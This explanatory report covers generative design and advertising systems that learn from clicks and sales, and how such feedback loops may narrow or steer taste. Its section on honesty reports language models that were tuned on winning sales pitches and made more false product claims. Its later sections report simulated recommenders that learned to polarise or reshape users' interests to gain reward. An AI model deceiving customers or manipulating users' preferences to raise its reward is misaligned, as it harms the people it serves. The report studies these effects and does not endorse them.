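# Generative design optimised on sales data, and whether it shapes the tastes it measures

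## What is the feedback loop, and what would it mean for taste to narrow?

In generative design optimised on sales data, a generative model (a program trained on existing examples to produce new ones) draws a dress or writes a song or an advertisement. The firm shows some of the results to customers and records their clicks, orders, plays, skips and returns, which together are called the sales signal here. This signal helps determine which designs the firm makes more of and what the next version of the model is trained on.

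Businesses like the arrangement because unsold stock is expensive, but critics worry about its effect on culture. *Sardine Girl Summer* (O'Dwyer, 2026), a newspaper column, gives the popular version of this worry under a headline about AI "deciding what we wear". According to the standfirst, "taste has never been entirely our own", but we could once spot the people we borrowed it from. Whether AI is shaping taste in this way depends on a chain of separate events, and arguments on the subject often treat several of them as one.

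### The loop in five steps

1. A system proposes designs.
2. The firm makes some of them, or mocks them up, and shows them to people.
3. People respond by clicking, buying, skipping or sending things back.
4. The firm records the responses.
5. The record guides the next designs.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sell It Before You Make It*, describe a working version at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. A merchant types a description of a garment, and an AI model returns a group of candidate images. The merchant picks the ones worth listing, or rewrites the description and tries again. Shoppers see photorealistic pictures of digital models wearing clothes that do not yet exist, and production starts only once enough orders come in. Click-through and conversion rates (roughly, the shares of viewers who click and who buy) were more than 13% higher in relative terms for the AI-generated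 items than for human-designed counterparts.

In this system, merchants' picks train the model and shoppers' orders determine what gets sewn, so shoppers presumably influence the model only through merchants who have learned what sells. *DesignBridge* (2026), a research tool for fashion designers, further trains its generator directly on users' likes, dislikes and comments on each design. Shein, the online fast-fashion retailer, runs a similar loop using small first batches instead of advance orders.

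The feedback loop between sales and design is older than generative AI. According to the opinion piece *AI is reweaving the future of fashion* (Yadav, 2026), Zara sends data from its tills and stock tags straight to its design and production teams, and new styles reach its stores within weeks. Generative models mostly change the first step, proposing designs. They make it easier, so a firm can test many more designs.

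### The three kinds of model

Alibaba's image generator is a diffusion model. In training, its developers add random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the text prompt.

A recommender ranks existing items for each user by predicted response and doesn't create new ones. It often bases the prediction on the purchases of similar customers, as in Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought". The ranking largely determines a design's exposure, meaning how often and how prominently people see it.

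A reward model uses past choices to score new outputs by how likely people are to pick them. Lin and colleagues' model takes the text description, the image and a profile of the merchant as inputs. If a merchant keeps two pictures from a group, the model is trained towards a target of one half for each of those and zero for the rest. A firm can use such scores to grade a generator's output or to train the generator.

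Researchers have studied feedback loops longest in recommender systems. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey, divides the loop into three parts: users produce data, the data train the model, and the model recommends items to users. Researchers usually assume a fixed catalogue, but in generative design the catalogue changes too, which is the main reason findings about recommenders only partly carry over.

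### Two shirts

A shop sells two shirts, A and B, and 5% of the people who see either one buy it. The shop shows A to 8,000 people and B to 2,000, so it sells 400 of A and 100 of B. A is four times as popular by sales, even though the two shirts are equally popular by taste, meaning what people like when they see the options on equal terms.

If the shop hands out its next 10,000 views in proportion to past sales, A gets 8,000 again and sells 400 again. The error does not grow, but the shop cannot correct it from sales figures alone. The error does grow if the shop favours winners more steeply. With views in proportion to the square of sales, A gets about 9,400 and B about 600, and the sales ratio rises from four to one to sixteen to one in a single round, although nobody's taste has changed. If the shop also instructs its generator to produce more shirts like A, the error affects which shirts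 are on offer as well as which ones are shown.

Dividing sales by views would reveal the tie, but this is hard in practice because views are not all equivalent. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), another survey, sorts the distortions in behavioural data into exposure bias (people cannot respond to what they never saw), position bias (they favour what appears at the top), conformity bias (they follow public opinion) and selection bias (they choose which items to rate). A 5% purchase rate for A also means less if the shop showed A mainly to people it already thought would buy it.

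*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves that when a system suggests links between the nodes of a network without correcting for exposure, each retraining shifts more of its recommendations towards nodes that are already seen often. Little-seen nodes gradually disappear from the recommendations, even when they are relevant. The correction keeps these relevant nodes in the recommendations.

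### Three meanings of "narrowing"

The claim that algorithms are narrowing taste can mean that shops offer less variety, that people buy less variety, or that people's tastes have changed. These changes don't always happen together.

The products on offer can be much more diverse than the products people buy, as a French culture ministry study of cinema films shows. *An Evaluation of the Diversity of the Film Market* sorted 5,650 films in six European countries into 19 categories by origin, language, type of producer, quality and age. It then calculated a diversity index for the films released and another for the tickets sold. For each pair of categories, the index multiplies how different they are by the share each one holds, then adds up the results. Releases scored 1.102 and tickets 0.751. The United Kingdom had the second most diverse releases of the six countries but the least diverse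 ticket sales. A range can also narrow without changing purchases, as when a shop drops a hundred shirts that nobody ever bought.

What people like is harder to observe, because neither the catalogue nor the sales records show it. To detect a change, someone has to offer people the options on equal terms before and after. Taste can also change without becoming less varied. Suppose half a town likes stripes and half likes checks, and ten years later half likes checks and half likes florals. If a design system caused that change, it steered taste without narrowing it, since the town's tastes are as varied as before.

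*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) makes a related distinction for automated decisions in general, between loops in which a decision changes who enters the data and loops in which it changes the individual. The two shirts are an example of the first kind. The claim that shopping systems shape taste requires the second kind, and psychologists have had to test by experiment whether exposure alone changes how much people like something.

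### Measuring variety

The most common measure of concentration in sales is the Gini coefficient, which is also used to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when a few products out of many account for almost all sales. The formula adds up the absolute differences in sales over all ordered pairs of products and divides by 2n²m, where n is the number of products and m is their average sales. For the two shirts, the differences add up to 300 + 300 = 600 and the divisor is 2 × 4 × 250 = 2,000, so the Gini is 0.3. With only two products it cannot exceed 0.5, so comparing catalogues of very different sizes can mislead.

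Entropy also measures how concentrated sales are. It is the sum of −p ln p over all products, where p is each product's share of sales. For shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.50. Raising e to that power gives an effective number of products, here about 1.65 out of a maximum of 2. Both measures are calculated from sales, so both show concentration caused by the shop's lopsided exposure, although tastes are evenly split.

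Neither is affected by how alike the products are. Analysts measure similarity by describing each design with numbers and calculating the distances between designs. On a colour scale from 0 to 10, for example, shirts at 0, 5 and 10 are 5, 5 and 10 apart, an average of 6.7. Shirts at 4, 5 and 6 are an average of 1.3 apart. If every shirt sells equally well, the Gini is 0 for both ranges, even though the shirts in the second are nearly the same colour.

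Average distance can miss duplicates. Four shirts at 0, 0, 10 and 10 also average 6.7, although they include only two designs. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 such measures, on simulated points and on text, against three components of diversity: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Average distance, the most widely used, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Another well-known measure, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), expresses diversity as an effective number of dissimilar items. It would give three for the range at 0, 5 and 10 and two for the one with duplicates, if the analyst treats those colours as completely different.

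Whether diversity appears to rise or fall can depend on how it is measured. In *How Should Cultural Diversity be Measured?*, Benhamou and Peltier (2007) studied French book publishing from 1990 to 2003. Diversity rose when they measured variety alone, but the evidence suggested a fall once they also took balance and disparity into account.

### One person's choices and everyone's

Individual diversity is the variety within one person's choices, and aggregate diversity is the variety across everyone's choices. Suppose four people each buy four shirts a year. At first, each person buys only their favourite style, which is different for each of them. Then a recommender shows them one another's favourites, and all four end up splitting their purchases between the same two styles. Each person now buys two styles instead of one, but the number of styles sold has fallen from four to two. The table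 adds a case in which everyone buys one shirt of each style. "Overlap" is the number of styles that two people have both bought, divided by the number that at least one of them has bought.

| | Styles per person | Styles sold in all | Gini of sales | Overlap between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps to a favourite | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone buys the same two | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone buys all four | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

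In the bottom row, people are as alike as they can be, yet sales are perfectly even. People becoming more alike and sales becoming more concentrated are therefore different findings, a point that Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) also make in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. They simulated markets of 50 consumers and 50 products. With a recommender that played down bestsellers, the average number of different products each person bought rose from 1.67 to 1.83, but the Gini of sales also rose, from 0.72 to 0.74. With a standard recommender, people bought fewer different products (1.47) and the Gini rose to 0.81. So whether individual choice broadens depends on the design of the recommender.

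Whether taste appears to narrow may also depend on when one looks. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real purchase and listening histories. At the end of the run, simulated users who relied more on recommendations generally had more evenly spread consumption than those who relied on them less. But at every fixed level of reliance, individual diversity fell over time. Individual diversity here is a Gini coefficient that measures how evenly a person's consumption is spread across the items they have already bought, not how many different items they buy. Someone who buys one style four times therefore scores 0, the same as someone who buys four styles once each.

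Some of the recommender literature uses "aggregate diversity" to mean the number of distinct items. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) criticises this measure as misleading when users far outnumber products. With a thousand shoppers for every shirt, nearly every shirt will reach at least one person, so the count can be high even if most shoppers get the same few shirts.

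### The links in the full claim

The full claim is that a firm takes its own influence for demand and, by designing to it, narrows what people like. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, put most of this into one mathematical model: users pick among a generator's outputs, the picks train the next generator, and preferences drift towards whatever it now produces. They note that earlier work largely held preferences fixed. The drift is an assumption of the model, and the evidence they cite for it comes from AI-assisted writing and creative work, a fair distance from shopping. Weaker claims need fewer links, since a catalogue can shrink without anyone's liking having moved. For the full claim, all of these must hold:

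1. Generated designs reach people in large enough numbers to matter beside everything else those people see.
2. Exposure changes what people click on and buy.
3. The firm reads the resulting sales as evidence of taste, without an adequate correction for exposure.
4. That reading governs the next designs, whether through retraining, a reward model or a merchant's judgement.
5. The next designs are less varied than they would have been without the loop, and too few fresh designs arrive from outside to make up the difference.
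6. What people see changes what they like, so that the change still appears when the options come on equal terms.
7. The changes last, and they run in the same direction for many people. If each shopper drifts somewhere different, individual tastes may narrow while the variety across the population holds steady or even grows.

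## How do generative systems turn clicks and sales into new designs?

The simplest way to feed sales into design is to give designers the figures. To automate this, a firm collects records of people choosing some designs over others, fits a reward model to those choices, and then adjusts the generator until its output scores highly on that model. Engineers developed the method largely for chatbots, where paid raters compare answers and the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In fashion and advertising, merchants and shoppers supply the comparisons in the normal course of business.

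### From choices to scores

The standard formula gives every option a score, r, and converts the scores into probabilities. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, use it to learn one person's visual style from as few questions as possible. The probability that someone picks option i out of n options is

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ)]

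where exp(r) means e to the power r. If three dresses score 2, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that 67% of people will pick the first, 24% the second and 9% the third. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between the scores matters: a dress that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time. To fit a reward model, engineers adjust it until the choices people really made come out as probable as possible.

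Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore rank the options on display against one another but don't show whether the person wanted any of them. The formula also has no term for exposure, so any position bias in the clicks carries over into the fitted model unless engineers correct for it or collect data from randomised tests.

### From scores to new designs

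Meta, the owner of Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. To tune the language model behind it, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, maximised the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y)

Here x is the input text, y is the model's new version, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the tuned model, π, have moved from those of the model before tuning, π₀. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The engineers added the last term, with its own weight α, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

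If length is ignored, the generator that maximises this objective produces each output with probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose a generator draws striped and plain shirts equally often, and 73% of shoppers would pick stripes over plain, which gives stripes a reward 1 point higher. With β at 1, the tuned generator draws stripes 73% of the time, matching the shoppers' preference. With β at 0.5 it draws them 88% of the time, and with β at 0.2 more than 99%. A firm that sets β low enough can turn a moderate majority preference into nearly all of its output, even if its reward model is perfectly accurate.

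Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. It takes pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those the generator gave before tuning.

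### Selling clothes before making them

Alibaba's system for clothes that do not yet exist, PerFusion, extends DPO from pairs to groups. In the company's data, merchants compare five candidate images at a time, and Lin and colleagues argue that breaking such a decision into pairs loses part of the comparison. In their version, the probability that a chosen image p beats every rejected image is

1 / [1 + Σ exp(rₙ − rₚ)]

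where the sum runs over the rejected images n. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, added up over the chosen images. (At one point the published derivation adds the probabilities themselves, but the final loss implies multiplying them.) If a merchant keeps two images out of five, each of the two starts with a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter, of beating the three rejects, because before tuning all the scores are equal. Training then pushes that figure up.

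The score r in this formula is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned generator's probability of making the image to the original generator's. Because nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a diffusion model, Lin and colleagues substitute a measure of how well each network predicts the noise added to the image. The better the tuned network predicts that noise compared with the original, the higher the image's score.

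Another network feeds in the merchant's profile, including product style and price level. In one demonstration, two stores submitted the same request for a slim-fit, long-sleeved, V-neck dress. One received plain designs with bell sleeves and the other received a more luxurious look with sequins, each matching that store's earlier records. Given a merchant's profile and one chosen and one rejected image from the same group, PerFusion's reward model ranked the chosen image higher about 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the best general-purpose scorer. On a public dataset of image preferences, its lead was only 76% to 74%. Lin and colleagues think this is because Alibaba's images already match the text well, so merchants choose between them on personal preference.

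Researchers call it curation when people choose among generated outputs and the chosen ones become training data. At Alibaba, merchants do the curating, and the training examples contain no record of shoppers' orders. If a design gets too few orders, the merchant can refund the buyers and drop it. Lin and colleagues expect merchants to list so many designs so quickly that the bestsellers cover the cost of the refunds.

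The "over 13%" improvement in the paper's abstract covers three separate results. AI-generated items had a click-through rate 17.81% higher than human-designed ones in search and 13.35% higher in recommendations, and their conversion rate was 17.27% higher. These increases are relative, so a conversion rate of 2% would rise to about 2.35%.

Lin and colleagues compared items within the same store and averaged the results across stores. They report that the platform treated both kinds equally in search and recommendations. Comparing within stores removes differences between stores, but it is not a randomised experiment. Merchants decided which ideas to give the generator and which images to list, and they may have listed only the most promising. Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. The first is that digital models produce better pictures than many small shops can. The second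 is that new designs go on sale within days instead of months, while a trend is still current. If the first is right, part of the gain comes from the pictures and would be weak evidence of which clothes people like.

A blind panel gives some support to that reading. Six fashion designers and two retail specialists scored images from 0 to 2 on six aspects, and the AI-generated items scored slightly lower on all of them, averaging 1.67 against 1.77 overall. The widest gap was in craft design, at 1.45 against 1.76. Shoppers also click and order before touching the garment, and the paper doesn't report return rates, which would show whether the clothes lived up to the pictures.

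### Earlier attempts to generate what people prefer

Researchers tried to generate clothes from purchase data well before diffusion models. Kang, Fang and colleagues presented one such system in *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models* (2017). *A Review of Modern Fashion Recommender Systems* (2022) counts it among the first to use a generative adversarial network (GAN) in fashion recommendation. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

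Kang and colleagues began with a recommender. It describes each customer's taste as a list of numbers and each product photo as another list, then predicts the customer's preference by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They trained it on Amazon clothing reviews to score the items a customer had reviewed above those the customer had not. Items the customer had never seen therefore counted as less preferred, which is the exposure problem again.

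Kang and colleagues then had the program generate new images instead of scoring existing photos. It searched the images the GAN could draw, starting from 64 random points and moving in whatever direction raised the customer's predicted preference, with a penalty for unrealistic pictures. The resulting images averaged 7.68 on the preference score, against 7.19 for the best-scoring real items in the catalogue, a gain of 6.8%. However, the program was maximising this same score, and no customer saw the designs. The generated images were also slightly less varied. Returning only the top-scoring images gave poor diversity, so the researchers drew at random from the candidates, with better odds for higher scores.

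Li, Ni and Yang (2024), in *Product Design Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, used data from a Chinese chain of photo booths, whose customers choose a decorative template and have their picture taken in it. They used the records of 2,195 customers to train a model that uses a person's facial features to estimate which templates they would choose. They averaged these estimates over all customers to give each template a popularity level. They then labelled the training images with these levels so that they could have the GAN generate a template with high predicted popularity.

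The chain's customers could only choose from the templates it already offered, so their choices contained no information about styles it had never tried. Li and colleagues therefore added photos from social media, reasoning that people who pose in front of a background probably like it. Such photos are one kind of reference data, meaning training data from outside the loop. The version with these outside preferences scored best on both the predictor and outside metrics. Neither is a sales test, but the result suggests a practical reason for firms to look beyond their own sales records.

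### Advertising

The link between customer response and new designs is closest in advertising, because a new ad costs almost nothing to make and responses arrive quickly. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) covers many earlier systems that optimised ad text directly for performance. One of them, from 2020, learned to rewrite ads by training on pairs from the same ad group whose click rates differed by more than 10%.

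Meta had unusually good data for learning which ad texts attract clicks, because many advertisers were already testing several texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and targeting fixed. Jiang and colleagues turned these tests into pairs, marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model. A model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. They used clicks because purchases, the real goal, are too rare to give a clear signal. Comparing pairs does not fully correct for differences in exposure, since Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing texts more often and may show two texts to different people within the same target group.

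A randomised experiment tested the finished model, AdLlama. For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from an otherwise similar model that only imitated a set of curated ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had click-through rates 6.7% higher, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so it is fairly certain that AdLlama raised click-through rates, but not by how much. These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Because the experiment compared two AI models, it did not test whether AI text performs better than what advertisers write themselves.

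AdLlama was trained once, on historical ads, and advertisers still chose which of its suggestions to run, up to five texts per ad. Jiang and colleagues propose training later versions on the results of the model's own ads, which would make the process a continuous loop. They also suggest that future work consider the diversity of ads across the platform alongside clicks.

A later system at Meta leaves the generator unchanged and uses past results to steer it. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, trained a ranking model on earlier randomised tests. The generator writes five variants of a human-written text, the ranking model ranks them, and the generator is given the ranking and writes five more. People review the best candidates, and a live test chooses among them. The test first shows every text equally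 often, then shifts views towards the texts most likely to be the best. It measures engagement per view, so a text can't win just by being shown more often.

In the main experiment, with 10 human texts and 40 AI variants, the best AI text got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one. In two further experiments, the difference was 46.7% and 36.2%. Because there were four times as many AI texts, one of them was likely to win even if the two kinds were equally good. In that case, AI texts would take all of the top six places, as they did here, about a quarter of the time. The ranker was poor at picking winners. The text it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, although its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human one. A firm that relied on such a model without a live test would often base its designs on the model's errors.

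Advertisers can tune pictures in the same way. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the Chinese retailer JD.com that keeps the product photo and generates the background. For each product, one model writes two background descriptions, an image generator paints both, and a reward model trained on shoppers' clicks picks the picture likely to get more clicks. The winner and loser then become a training pair for the model that writes the descriptions, so nobody has to look at either picture during tuning.

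Optimising for clicks alone can produce backgrounds that don't suit the product. For example, sporty backgrounds may raise clicks for running shoes, and a model may then put the same backgrounds behind cosmetics. Chen and colleagues added a second set of training pairs in which only the product information differs, to make the model match the background to the product. They report higher click rates in live use.

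### What tuning for sales did to honesty

Training on clicks or orders rewards whatever persuaded the customer, including false claims. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effect with simulated shoppers. Two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, another language model played 20 customers with different life stories, who each read two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the two models also learned to predict the customers' comments. A separate model checked the pitches against the original product descriptions.

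| Model | Trained on | Gain in win rate over the untuned model (percentage points) | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The simulated customers had no way to check the models' claims. In one example, a tuned model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a material the product description didn't mention.

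The paper's headline result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows of the table. The 6.3% is for Llama trained only on winning pitches, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms. The 14.0% is for Llama trained on comments as well. The absolute changes are also small. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about 3,200 extra misleading pitches per million. Misrepresentation rose most with Qwen, but its sales hardly improved, so the increase was not a trade-off for higher sales.

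El and Zou also showed real people pairs of descriptions, one from the untuned Llama and one from the version trained on comments. In 520 of 925 cases (56%), people said the tuned model's description would make them more likely to buy. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, at least in their stated intentions. Neither the simulated nor the real customers received a product, so nobody could send one back or leave a bad review. A firm that included returns in its sales signal would penalise some of these false claims.

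### Retailers' design tools

Large US retailers have adopted generative tools that leave much more to their staff. Walmart (2025) describes one called Trend-to-Product, which collects trend data from the internet and from "tastemakers" and drafts mood boards with colours, textures and collection names. Designers and merchants refine the boards using their own experience and sell-through data (the share of earlier items' stock that sold), so sales influence the designs through the staff who read the data. The tool then writes the instructions for suppliers. Walmart says the whole design process takes about an hour and products reach the shelves in six to eight weeks, about 18 weeks faster than before.

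Target's equivalent, Trend Brain, analyses images and text about trends for the company's own brands. Target (2025) says it used the tool to confirm greens, berries and blues as "must-have colors for fall", then included them in its fall collection. ASD Market Week's *Target Pilots Trend Brain to Boost Retail Agility and Speed to Market*, a trade article, adds that Target responded to early signals in swimwear with small, fast orders, much as Shein does, and that designers still decide which trends suit their brand.

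Both companies publish figures on speed, but not on whether the resulting clothes sell better. The speed is also hard to credit to AI alone. Glossy's *Moving even faster*, another trade report, puts Target's turnaround for new products at up to 80% faster than a year earlier, and lists generative AI as one of three causes, along with earlier prediction of trends and stockpiles of raw material.

### How much of the loop is automated

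The table ranks the commercial systems from most to least automated, based on how directly customers' responses change the generator's output. It leaves out systems that researchers tested only on predictors or simulated buyers.

| System | What customers' responses do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| JD.com's ad images | Clicks train the reward model, which picks the examples that tune the system | Nothing during tuning |
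| Meta's AdLlama | Clicks train the reward model, which tunes the generator | Advertisers pick or edit the texts |
| Meta's live ad tests | Engagement trains the ranker and selects the final text, while the generator stays fixed | Reviewers approve the candidates |
| Alibaba's PerFusion | Orders determine which garments go into production | Merchants write the prompts and pick the images, and their picks train the model |
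| Walmart's and Target's trend tools | Sales influence designs through staff | Designers choose and refine the designs |

Clothing design is less automated than advertising partly because mistakes cost more. A weak ad wastes some views before the system drops it, whereas a weak dress can leave a retailer with unsold stock. Taking orders before production removes much of that cost, and with it one reason to keep a merchant between shoppers and the generator.

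## What happens when a forecast of demand changes the demand?

All of these systems estimate what customers want from their past behaviour, and the firm then gives more stock or display to the products likely to sell best. Extra display usually brings extra sales, so the estimate partly causes the sales that confirm it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of forecasts that influence what they predict, and of what happens when a firm keeps retraining its model on the results.

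The problem is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast can still come true. Suppose publishing a forecast between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome between 0 and 1, and small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. If you plot the outcome against the forecast, the curve must meet the line on which the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true even after people react to it.

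This argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that a firm will find it by retraining or that anyone would be better off with it.

### A shop that retrains on its own sales

Suppose a shop gives a style a share s of its display. Demand per unit of display is 0.2 + 0.3s, where 0.2 is the style's own appeal and 0.3s is the extra demand from people seeing it more. The display costs the shop s²/2, because each extra bit of space displaces something more valuable than the last. Profit is therefore s(0.2 + 0.3s) − s²/2.

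The shop doesn't know this formula. Each season it treats last season's demand, d, as fixed and chooses the share that maximises ds − s²/2, which is s = d. It starts with almost no display, records a demand of 0.20 and gives the style 20% of the space. Demand then rises to 0.26, so the shop raises the share to 26%, then to 27.8%, and the share eventually settles at 28.6%. At that point forecast and actual demand are both 0.286, so retraining changes nothing.

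If display had no effect on demand, the share would have stayed at 20%. Ordinary retraining raised demand per unit by 43%, even though nobody at the shop was trying to make the style more popular.

A shop that knew the formula would give the style half the display, because its profit simplifies to 0.2s − 0.2s², which is highest when s is 0.50. It would earn 0.050, compared with 0.041 at the point where retraining settles. Planning with the formula would therefore change demand more than retraining, which changes it unintentionally.

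### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues' general version has four parts. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers chosen in training (in the shop, just the share s). A data record is z (in the shop, the demand per unit of display). The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a record, so a firm wants it low. In the shop, the loss is the profit with its sign reversed, s²/2 − zs. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that the firm will collect after it deploys the model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ.

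The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable point is a model that has the lowest average loss on the data from its own deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. In the shop, 0.286 is stable and 0.50 is optimal. The optimum isn't stable, because a shop that started at 0.50 and retrained would record a demand of 0.35, cut the share to 35%, and drift down to 28.6% as it kept retraining.

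Retraining is certain to reach a stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of soil.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a minimum on how sharply it curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value.
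- β is the smoothness of the loss, a maximum on how fast its slope (with respect to the parameters) changes as the parameters or the data change.

A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times as much, and that shift moves the retrained model by at most β/γ times as much. Each round of changes is therefore at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before, and the changes die away if this number is below 1. In the shop, ε is 0.3 and β and γ are both 1, so the distance to the stable point shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size each season.

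If demand were 0.2 + 1.2s instead, ε would be 1.2 and the condition would fail. The share would go from 20% to 44% to 73%, and then the style would fill the display. A different failure occurs when people react against the forecast. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model that retrains on the latest outcome then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A style that people want only while it is rare could behave like this.

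The theory also shows that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. For the shop, this limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.21.

### When changing the customers pays

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the effect of a new model into learning, which is doing better on the current data, and steering, which is changing the data in the model's favour. Suppose the shop at 28.6% considers going to 50%. On its current sales figures, profit would fall from 0.041 to 0.018. But the extra display would raise demand, which would add 0.032 and bring profit to 0.050.

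A shop can't find the optimum from its existing data alone. Another survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), explains that a shop can check whether its model is stable by retraining it once, but to confirm that the model is optimal, it has to know how every other model would perform after deployment. In practice, it can approach the optimum by trying several versions on customers and keeping the ones that earn most.

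A firm can make this kind of selection without meaning to change anyone. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if it exists but training doesn't lead the model to act on it. In the paper's simple test, a model forecasts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best forecast for each would be 0 if forecasts didn't affect outcomes. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict.

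Ordinary training almost never produced learners that sacrificed accuracy now for an easier task later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to make this sacrifice, even though the measure of success was the same.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing people a topic raises their interest in it, and people come back more often if they like what is at the top. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The range of users shrank too, usually to a single type after a few hundred steps. The researchers programmed the drift into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real readers change this way. But they found that changing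 the training method could make the drift larger even when the goal stayed the same. A retailer that runs several recommenders for months and keeps the ones with the best sales uses a similar kind of selection.

Other systems are designed to plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps, so a recommendation now can be worthwhile for the clicks it brings much later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal diagram of such a recommender. One arrow goes from today's recommendation to the user's opinions tomorrow, and another from those opinions to tomorrow's clicks. Since clicks are the reward, the system can earn it by changing the user's opinions.

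They argue that better records wouldn't remove this route. In their example, Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The data don't capture the relevant opinions, but recommendations can still affect them.

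Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on simulated users of a political media site. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made later ones matching their new views succeed more often. As in the news simulation, the users were designed so that recommendations could polarise them.

### How much power does a firm have?

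The gain from steering depends on how much a firm can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a user, z(u) is that user's data under the firm's present system, f is another system the firm could use, and z_f(u) is what the user's data would be under f. dist measures the difference between z(u) and z_f(u). Performative power, P, is the largest average change in behaviour the firm could cause. The paper proves that the advantage of planning over ordinary training is at most 4LP, so a firm with almost no power gains almost nothing by planning.

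In one theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and less when customers have good alternatives. If two firms sell perfect substitutes, their power can fall to zero.

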